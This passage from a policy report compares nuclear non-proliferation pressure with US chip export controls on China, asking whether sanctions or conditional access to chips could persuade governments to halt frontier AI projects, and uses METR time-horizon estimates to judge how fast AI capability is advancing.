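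An AI project's progress is also much harder to judge than a nuclear project's. A uranium enrichment plant or a stock of plutonium shows roughly how close a state is to a bomb, but AI has no similar stages. The best-known substitute is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which mostly involve software.

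The 27-hour figure is imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for the tasks. The rate of growth barely changed, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmark is a poor guide to real work. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Models are also weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the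 tests useful.

Better access does not fully solve the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about what it meant. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. A foreign government would normally see far less. It might think a rival's project was in its early stages when the rival thought it was nearly finished, and the two would then disagree about what kind of deal was possible.

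### The pace of AI and the pace of diplomacy

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold each year. Nuclear diplomacy has often been much slower. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in 2002, the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, and the nuclear deal followed in July 2015. At the estimated rate, the horizon would double 28 times in the eight and a half years between the first sanctions and the deal, though the trend can't be reliably extrapolated that far. Even the quickest part of the process, from an interim agreement in November 2013 to the final deal, took almost 20 months. In that time, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 1,200 hours, or seven months of full-time work.

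Iran is only one case, and pressure on a closely dependent ally could work much faster, but the comparison still suggests that governments could miss the period in which Bas and Coe expect a late deal. Suppose a rival becomes seriously alarmed when a project is within a factor of ten of some dangerous capability. At METR's rate, the two governments would have about a year to negotiate. If the horizon estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, the start of that year would shift by more than four months in either direction. A disagreement as large as the one between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal data would shift it by about 18 months, so the whole period could pass before the governments agreed that it had begun.

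There may be more time if Naam is right that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Governments can also shorten negotiations by drafting an agreement before they need it. Limits on chips or electrical power would probably last longer than limits on what a model can do, since new factories and power stations take years to build. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so these limits would need regular revision.

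### Governments as single decision-makers

Both the formula and Bas and Coe's model treat a government as one person weighing gains and losses. This is most misleading when the people who would suffer the punishment do not control the project. In the dependent state from the table, for example, the finance ministry might put the punishment at 80, because sanctions would damage trade, while the security service that runs the project puts it at 10. At the average of 45, continuing is worth 17.5 and stopping 18, so the state should stop. But at the security service's own figure, continuing is worth 35. If the leader listens to the security service, the project continues.

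A smaller measure that hit the security service directly might work better than broad sanctions. But the government imposing it would have to know who makes the decision, which is difficult to tell in Beijing and not always easy in Washington. The leader's estimate of p is also unreliable, because it usually comes from the people running the project, who have reason to exaggerate it. A Chinese estimate of r or d depends partly on guesses about American elections, because Congress and the next president also shape American policy.

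Governments also refuse demands because giving in would humiliate them, which the formula leaves out. Terms for humiliation and elections would be easy to add, but a formula with enough adjustable terms can fit any decision after it is made. The formula is more useful for working out which change would matter most to a government than for predicting what that government will do.

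## Threats against states that depend on the one threatening

Since the late 1970s the United States has threatened to cut off aid and trade to countries that try to build nuclear weapons. These threats have seldom stopped a programme already under way. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, counted 22 attempts for his book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), of which three succeeded. In a discussion of the book, *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann calls this 14 per cent success rate "pretty dismal". The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

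Miller nevertheless regards the policy as a success. He thinks it mostly affected countries that never started a programme and so aren't among the 22.

### Counting the countries that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons program. If their country relies heavily on American trade and protection, and they believe the threat, they will probably not start one. The leaders who go ahead either have little to lose or want the bomb enough to accept the loss. Because of this selection effect, Washington imposes sanctions mainly on the governments least likely to give in.

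Suppose that 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb. Fifteen never start because they fear sanctions, and five start anyway. Washington imposes sanctions on those five, and one gives up. Someone who looks only at the sanctions imposed will find one success in five, or 20 per cent. But the policy has dissuaded 16 of the 20 governments, which is 80 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure is correct only if all 15 governments stayed out because of the threat. Some might have done so anyway, because a bomb is expensive or because they had no serious enemy. If ten of the 15 would never have started, the threat made a difference to six of the ten governments that would otherwise have had a programme. If 14 would never have started, it made a difference to only two of six. Nobody can directly observe how many would never have started, so the number that the threat kept from starting is always an estimate.

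Miller's solution is to compare countries that depend on the United States with countries that don't. If the threat matters, the dependent countries should be less likely to start a nuclear weapons program, at least once the threat has become believable. He dates that change to about 1976, when Congress began passing laws that required presidents to punish certain nuclear activities. Before then, a government could reasonably expect Washington to do little more than complain. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment equipment without accepting full inspection, and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 did much the same for reprocessing.

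He tested the idea on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on a new list of American sanctions episodes. His measures of dependence included a country's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it received, and the American troops on its soil. After 1976, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This remained true when he accounted for NPT membership, which also lowered the odds.

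Counting nuclear weapons programmes gives some idea of the size of the effect. According to a Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards. The dates are disputed. In a widely used list reproduced in Lanoszka (2018), *Atomic Assurance*, Iran and Iraq both started in 1976, and Algeria, Romania and Syria started after 1980. That list has 11 starts between 1960 and 1980, five of them by countries aligned with the United States: Argentina, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa and Taiwan. None of the three later starters was an American ally, although Taiwan resumed its programme in 1987. If US-aligned countries had kept starting programmes at the earlier rate, seven or eight more would have done so by 2012.

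That is a large drop, but the sanctions laws can't explain all of it. Several of the most likely candidates had already tried, and the Cold War ended about ten years into the later period. The totals are also so small that reclassifying two or three countries would noticeably change the comparison.

Miller's theory also predicts that sanctions will stop a programme that has already started if they come as a surprise. A government may have begun believing that Washington would do nothing, as he thinks Taiwan and South Korea did. Or it may have expected American sanctions and then found that many other countries joined in, as happened to Iraq and, for a time, to Iran.

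### Taiwan

Taiwan's government became interested in nuclear weapons after China tested one in October 1964. In 1969 it bought a research reactor from Canada, the same type India used to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. It also tried to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German company, but gave up in 1973 after the United States objected. Its scientists kept working on reprocessing in their own laboratories.

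In 1976 international inspectors found gaps in Taiwan's fuel records, and that August the Washington Post reported that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel. American diplomats warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised in September that Taiwan would do no reprocessing, but in the spring of 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan also shut down the research reactor, dismantle its reprocessing equipment and end any work with an obvious military use. Taiwan was then building nuclear power stations of American design that would run on American fuel, and it had no source of advanced weapons or military protection other than the United States. Taiwan complied, and American experts came to check.

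Taiwan's fear that the United States would abandon it was justified. On 1 January 1979 Washington transferred diplomatic recognition to Beijing, and a year later its defence treaty with Taiwan ended. By 1987 Taiwanese scientists were building another installation that could separate plutonium. The Americans knew because the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, was a CIA informant. He left for the United States in January 1988, days before President Chiang died. American officials took the evidence to Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, and demanded that the work stop, and Taiwan permanently closed the research reactor.

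Taiwan gave in both times, which supports Miller. But few states have depended more on the United States, and Taiwan still resumed the work within about ten years. Lanoszka stresses how often it evaded American pressure. Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, suggests that Taiwan may have believed the threats all along. It might have continued because it expected Washington to desert it whether or not it obeyed, in which case larger threats would have achieved nothing and only a more believable promise could have helped. Or it might have thought it could keep the work secret, in which case Colonel Chang, who exposed it, mattered most.

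### South Korea

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme after the United States decided to withdraw troops. In 1970 the Nixon administration, having barely consulted Seoul, announced it would withdraw about 20,000 soldiers, roughly a third of its force there. President Park Chung-hee set up a secret weapons committee, and by 1974 he had approved work on a bomb. His government negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a research reactor from Canada.

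India's nuclear test in May 1974 led Washington to scrutinise purchases of nuclear technology more closely, and by the end of the year American officials had worked out that President Park was seeking nuclear weapons. Under American and Canadian pressure, South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, but it kept its contract for a French reprocessing plant. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, then warned that Seoul was endangering American finance for its second nuclear power station, and eventually its whole relationship with the United States. American diplomats also lobbied France and Canada. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. In May the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review all its relations with Seoul if the weapons work continued. Park suspended the programme by the end of that year.

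The threats to finance and technology came when they were likely to work. Oil prices had quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, South Korea imported all its oil, and Park had staked his rule on economic growth. The programme was also at an early stage, so he was giving up a plan and some contracts rather than a weapon. Lanoszka thinks this made South Korea an easy target when Washington wanted to show that it was serious.

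Jimmy Carter then revived South Korea's doubts about American protection by promising, during his election campaign, to withdraw all American ground troops from the country. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that one way to prevent a weapons programme would be to give South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan. South Korea already had one, backed by a treaty and by American nuclear weapons on its territory, and the scientist's ignorance appalled the ambassador. Lanoszka takes this as evidence that allies judge a promise of protection largely by the soldiers stationed with them. Carter eventually dropped his plan. South Korea never built a bomb, but it kept breaking its inspection commitments into the early 1980s.

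### West Germany

West Germany promised in October 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and joined NATO the following year. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, examines events up to 1969 and finds that Bonn remained interested in nuclear weapons and that Washington had to threaten West Germany, although historians often treat the 1954 promise as having settled the matter.

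Gerzhoy doubts that an ally in danger can ever be sure of its protector, whatever the treaty says, because presidents and interests change. This challenges the usual theory that an ally with a reliable protector doesn't need its own bomb. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, repeats Gerzhoy's figure that 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Several of them had American troops and American nuclear weapons on their soil at the time. According to Gerzhoy, the protector therefore has to both threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally builds a bomb and promise to keep or strengthen it if the ally refrains. The threat works only if the ally needs the protection.

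West Germany badly needed American protection, with Soviet armies stationed across its eastern border. In 1956 American newspapers reported that the United States was considering large troop cuts in Europe. Within two years West Germany had joined France and Italy in a plan to develop nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the plan when he returned to power in France in 1958. The United States then offered West Germany a part in a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. West Germany would have shared control of the missiles, but the United States would have kept a veto over their use. During the same years American leaders made it clear that they might withdraw their troops if West Germany acted independently.

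President Johnson let the Multilateral Force drop after 1964, partly because the Soviet Union would not agree to a non-proliferation treaty while the force remained on offer. West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons revived, but it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

Miller admires Gerzhoy's article but finds it unclear how much reassurance an ally needs, because if troops and joint planning were enough, the loss of the Multilateral Force should not have mattered so much. He also asks why West Germany did not foresee the American threats and decide from the start not to seek nuclear weapons. His answer is that the United States had no reputation for punishing nuclear programmes until the 1970s.

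Lanoszka is more sceptical. He finds that Washington tried several ways of reassuring Bonn with little result, and had trouble using its economic power to win German concessions. He thinks domestic politics better explains why West Germany accepted the NPT, and the timing of the signature supports this view. Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, became chancellor in October 1969, and his government signed about five weeks later. American threats may well explain why West Germany got no further with a weapon during the 1960s, but they are a less convincing explanation for why it finally signed.

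### Pakistan

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India. The United States suspended aid in 1977 over Pakistan's plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, and France withdrew from the deal the next year. But by then Pakistani engineers were building an enrichment plant at Kahuta using designs taken from the Netherlands. The Carter administration found out and cut off aid again in April 1979.

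In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistani territory to supply the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress waived the nuclear sanctions on Pakistan. From 1985 the Pressler Amendment allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. American aid then stopped again. By that time Pakistan had probably been able to build a bomb for several years, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

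Pakistan depended on American aid, which Washington had promised in law to withdraw, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Washington depend on Pakistan too. In the worked example earlier in this report, a fall in the chance of punishment from 50 to 10 per cent would raise the value of continuing from 20 to 36 for the dependent state. Pakistan's government saw a similar fall within weeks, for reasons unrelated to its nuclear programme.

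Rewards did not stop Pakistan either. In the discussion among Saunders and colleagues, Coe argues that they failed because Pakistan expected to receive them whether or not it stopped. He thinks rewards, like sanctions, should work when they are large and the target believes they depend on what it does. Miller replies that he never claimed otherwise, and he thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked in Pakistan.

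### Was it the threat of sanctions?

Coe accepts Miller's main finding, but two other reviewers are less sure that sanctions explain the decline in new programmes. Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology also began to coordinate their export rules in the mid-1970s, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Fewer countries may have started programmes because the equipment was harder to buy. Miller answers that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have, and export rules should have hindered both groups. The NPT alone does not explain the decline either, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes in the first six years after it came into force.

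The historian Jayita Sarkar makes a more basic objection, that the American economy was in decline in the 1970s and Washington could not easily bully its West European and Japanese allies because it needed their help to manage the world economy. She also lists exceptions besides Pakistan. Carter kept nuclear fuel flowing to India after its test, for example, and Washington kept quiet in 1979 about what may have been a South African nuclear test. She argues that a policy with so many exemptions was universal only in intention. Miller grants the exemptions but says that American behaviour still changed a great deal, since Washington had considered helping France with its bomb before 1964. West European countries had exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries by 1980, and he finds no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards.

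Miller's reply to Macdonald on the pattern of new programmes is good. He is weaker on Macdonald's criticism that Miller mostly infers what the target governments thought from what they did. Miller agrees that more documents from inside those governments would have helped. Without them, it is hard to tell a government that feared sanctions from one that had lost interest.

Lanoszka objects to the theory on different grounds. American officials pressured Taiwan and South Korea quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have noticed. If they didn't, the two episodes could hardly have deterred them. He also doubts that Washington always acted for the sake of non-proliferation, because it wanted better relations with China and a Taiwanese bomb would have hindered that.

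His most important argument is that threatening to abandon an ally may strengthen its desire for a bomb, since allies usually want one because they fear abandonment. He concludes that economic and technological pressure works best, if the ally also relies on its protector in those areas. Harvard University's Belfer Center describes a similar vulnerability in countries with nuclear power stations. These countries have more of the skills needed for a bomb, but sanctions can cripple their energy supply, and other governments can monitor them more easily.

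A survey published in 2025 offers some evidence on threats of abandonment. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts in 16 European NATO countries rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would support their own country acquiring nuclear weapons. The average was 1.88. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined that the United States had abandoned them unconditionally, by refusing to defend them or withdrawing its troops. It rose less, to 2.18, when they imagined an American president threatening not to defend them unless they spent more on their armed forces.

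This gives some support to Lanoszka, because even a conditional threat raised interest, and some to Gerzhoy, because making the threat conditional reduced the damage by about a third. But the threat concerned military spending, so the result does not show what happens when an ally can keep its protection by giving up the bomb. When respondents chose reasons why their governments were not currently seeking nuclear weapons, they picked the alliance itself, international norms and national identity more often than sanctions or the risk of losing American protection. People may not like to admit that their country is afraid of an ally, but the answers fit Lanoszka's emphasis on reassurance better than Miller's on sanctions.

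The two agree about more than Lanoszka's criticisms suggest. Both think it is easier to keep a state from starting than to make it stop, and both expect pressure to work best on a state that relies on the United States for more than soldiers. They disagree mainly about how many of the states that never started would have started without the threat. The evidence for some deterrent effect is fairly strong, because dependent states changed their behaviour more than others did, but the evidence for a large effect is much weaker.

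### Which states resemble Taiwan in the 1970s?

In 1977, Taiwan needed American reactor fuel and protection, and it had no one else to turn to. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that the United States has to be strong relative to other great powers as well as to its target. Otherwise the target can replace what it loses, or pursue its weapons under another power's protection.

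Civil nuclear power shows how rival suppliers can weaken a threat to withhold technology. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium in return for American nuclear technology. It settled for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. American companies have supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built reactors begun since 2000, compared with 19 from Russia and China. The position in AI chips is almost the reverse. Huawei makes so few compared with Nvidia that, for now, a government that lost access to American chips could not replace them from China on the scale a frontier project needs.

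Among the states that have some of what a frontier project needs, Japan and South Korea are the most like Taiwan in the 1970s. They run their AI on American processors, rely on American forces, and can hardly ask Beijing to protect them instead. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, expects that Washington can still use its role as protector to keep both from seeking nuclear weapons. If Lanoszka is right, Washington would do better to threaten their chip supply than to threaten to withdraw troops, because a frightened ally would want its own military AI even more. South Korea could retaliate somewhat by slowing its deliveries of memory chips. Taiwan is now harder to threaten than it was in 1977, because American companies can't do without its chip factories.

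The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia need American export licences for the best chips and American help with their defence. By that measure they are about as dependent as Taiwan was. But they also have oil, military bases and a lot of money to invest in American companies, so they could come to resemble Pakistan in the 1980s. Miller worries that the great powers might similarly hesitate to press Saudi Arabia over nuclear weapons because each wants it on its side. A Gulf ruler who expects that hesitation will take any American threat less seriously.

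The United Kingdom depends on American chips and on American companies for much of its frontier research, but Washington would have little reason to threaten such a close partner unless it had stopped its own AI work. France buys the same chips, but it has nuclear weapons that it built despite American opposition. India also defied American pressure over its nuclear weapons and has no defence treaty with the United States, though it would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere. Western countries have already cut Russia off from most of what they could withhold, so any effective threat against a Russian project would now have to come from China.

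Even for the most dependent states, AI lacks the kind of rule that helped in the nuclear cases. The laws of the 1970s specified which activities would bring penalties, so a government could work out in advance what it would lose. No American law penalises a country for starting a frontier AI project, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI. The absence of a Japanese or Emirati frontier project is therefore not a success for deterrence. Those governments have faced no threat, and the cost of such a project is probably enough to explain why they have not started one.

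The target also needs a reason to trust the arrangement. West Germany was more willing to do without nuclear weapons while it expected a share in controlling American ones. The AI equivalent might be guaranteed access to the best American models, with some say over how the United States uses them. If Washington offered this and later withdrew it, as it did with the Multilateral Force, it could give its allies a stronger reason to build their own models.

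A chip embargo might work rather well as a penalty. It would hurt less at first than an embargo on nuclear fuel, because a power station needs new fuel every year or two, whereas chips keep running after the seller cuts off supplies. But the world's stock of compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a country that had 1 per cent of it and could buy no more would have less than a tenth of 1 per cent two years later. It could keep using its existing systems but could not stay near the frontier.

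### Why China and the United States are different

No foreign government protects the United States, so none can threaten to stop. Its most important suppliers all rely on it for their own defence. The record of American pressure on weaker countries is therefore little guide to how anyone could pressure the United States.

China depends on foreign technology, but it has nuclear weapons, no protector to lose and a growing chip industry. Like the five governments that started in the example of the 20, it already has frontier projects, and it has continued them under the American chip controls that began in October 2022. The low success rate that misleads people about dependent states is probably the right one to use for China.

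Under Miller's theory, sanctions could stop a programme in a country like that only if they were much worse than its leaders expected. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands might together manage an embargo that severe. But China's leaders have had four years of tightening controls to help them imagine one, and they have been keeping Nvidia chips from their own companies, probably in part to prepare for it.

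## Withholding chips and offering access to them

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. Export controls like these can delay a frontier AI project without changing the mind of the government behind it, but to dissuade that government, they have to make stopping look better than continuing. They might do this by making the project more expensive, by making access to chips a reward for certain conduct, or by showing how much another state will sacrifice to stop the project.

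In the earlier worked example, if nobody threatened a punishment or offered a reward, the controls would have to raise the cost of the dependent state's project from 10 to more than 56 to make it stop. For the great power, the cost would have to rise above 100.

Pressure can be lighter when it comes with a conditional offer of chips. Wilse-Samson argues in *Foundations of Economic Statecraft* that even modest restrictions can succeed if they hit a real weakness and leave the target a way out. The target has to know what it must do to get the chips and believe it will then receive them. However, chips are an awkward reward for giving up frontier AI, because the same chips that run existing models for customers can also help train new ones. Reactor fuel, by comparison, can't go straight into a bomb. The offer makes most sense for a state that accepts a limit on training and wants chips to run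 existing models, though someone then has to check how it uses them.

Controls can also signal resolve, because they hurt the state that imposes them. Nvidia loses sales when Washington blocks exports to China, so the controls show that the US government cares a lot about Chinese AI. Beijing might conclude that harsher measures will follow if it continues its AI projects. It might also conclude that Washington wants to keep China weak whatever China does, which would be a reason to speed those projects up. Wilse-Samson thinks Chinese policymakers see the controls as an attempt to block their country's rise.

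### The Cold War embargo and the nuclear suppliers

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies, and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of forbidden goods, which came to include computers and software.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares CoCom with the controls on China and finds CoCom's effect hard to isolate. Philip Hanson, who wrote an authoritative study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement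 had let Soviet engineers catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

Export controls can gain time, but they did not stop Soviet leaders from wanting computers. In the late 1960s they decided to copy IBM's System/360, and their agents obtained other technology through smuggling, spying and purchases in third countries. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped make submarine propellers quieter, which American analysts discovered only in 1987. *Hard Then, Harder Now* blames the Soviet lag mainly on an economy that could not make good use of the technology it did get. Chinese companies are much better at using technology, so similar controls may gain less time against China.

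In the 1980s CoCom's members relaxed their export rules for China to reward it for siding with them against the Soviet Union. They did not ask it to give up any weapons programme.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, started meeting in London the next year. In 1978 they published common rules that required inspection of whatever they sold and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 they agreed that any country other than the NPT's five nuclear-armed states would have to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities before it could buy a reactor or fuel.

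These rules may have discouraged some governments from starting, as Macdonald suggested in the dispute over Miller's findings. They had less effect on governments that had already started. Canada stopped helping India, which delayed a half-built power reactor in Rajasthan by several years, but Indian engineers finished it and learned to build others. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Argentina began a secret enrichment plant in 1978, after the United States had restricted its supply of enriched uranium, and announced it in 1983. The restriction seems to have strengthened Argentina's wish to enrich its own fuel.

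In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 rule. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its military reactors and its bombs. The offer of access gave the suppliers more inspection and the United States a closer partner, while India's weapons programme continued.

### The controls on China since 2022

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for Nvidia's best AI chips and for advanced chipmaking equipment |
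| October 2023 | Caught the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China to get round the first rule |
| December 2024 | Added the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, another weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| July 2025 | Promised to license the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Required licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

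CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says the first rule aimed to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing and to prevent China from making its own advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. For two years Washington mostly closed gaps left by earlier rules, but in 2025 its policy became harder to predict. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that it expected licences for the H20 chip. Nvidia and its rival AMD then agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their Chinese revenues in return for licences, according to UnHerd. Selling exemptions to its own controls does little to signal the government's resolve.

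On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The same day, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s, in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, had refused nearly all applications to sell such chips to China and now considers them case by case. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. But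 few chips reached Chinese developers, because Beijing held up the imports.

Chinese companies have other ways to get chips. Some buy from smugglers, and US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may also have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. In May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023.

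They could also rent the chips abroad, but the rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a lot of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have Chinese parent companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked sites. A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would take roughly fifty years to match the largest known training run of 2025, but only about five weeks to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Data centres that already serve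 Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules. Similar pressure on third countries caused political crises between Washington and its allies during the Cold War. The governments of Malaysia and Brazil have even less reason to share Washington's fears about China than Cold War allies had to share its fears about the Soviet Union.

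### What has Washington asked Beijing to do?

In public, at least, Washington has never told Beijing that it would lift the controls if China limited its AI development.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. He also described export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries, with Russia as his example, but named nothing China could do to avoid those costs.

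Sullivan's aim leaves little room for such a condition, because a government that wants the largest possible lead gains from withholding chips whatever China does. Under the earlier policy, as CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes it, Washington denied technology that was likely to serve military purposes or would erode an American advantage, so China could at least try to show that a purchase was harmless.

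When the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese leaders asked her to reduce the controls. She told reporters, "We don't negotiate on matters of national security" (McDonald 2023, *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*), but she agreed to exchange information about the controls, hoping to improve compliance. Before the trip, senior members of Congress had urged her to declare the controls non-negotiable. Their letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published, added that China should expect more controls. A Chinese leader who read it would have had little reason to offer a concession.

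Washington did bargain with technology controls in 2025, but to obtain minerals. In May it stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China, and in July it lifted the ban after Beijing agreed to approve exports of rare earths. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the H20 decision to the same deal. That October in Busan, Trump and President Xi Jinping promised to avoid major escalations, especially over chips and rare earths. Washington can therefore trade away a control when it wants something badly enough. But China had restricted the minerals first, so Washington was responding to pressure as much as applying it.

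The January 2026 rule on H200s sets many conditions, but most concern American supply and testing. Chinese buyers must not put the chips to military use, and they must keep out users whom American rules bar. Otherwise they may train whatever they like. The November rule also requires nothing of Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" in the title is the US government's term for AI in general.

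China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), but coercion normally involves a demand, and this rule has none. The commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved, with a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. American officials may have proposed terms in private, but neither government has behaved as though a bargain over AI were close.

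The controls on China have therefore tested how much harm losing access to chips does and, rather inconsistently, whether the United States is willing to keep withholding them. Nobody knows whether Beijing would have accepted a conditional offer of access to chips in 2022, when it trusted American supplies more than it does now.

### The effect on Chinese AI

Chinese developers have fewer good chips than they want. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, a small share for an economy of its size.

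The November rule could make the shortage worse. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its releases to at least double if it loses all its computing abroad. If each release brought the same improvement as before, the company would fall about six months further behind for every year this lasted, but a longer gap might allow a bigger improvement each time. The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which has not yet happened, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the controls.

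Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has already missed its November 2026 deadline for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Chips are only part of the problem, because American companies have also got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic took these measures themselves. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two pressures together, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the delay comes from each.

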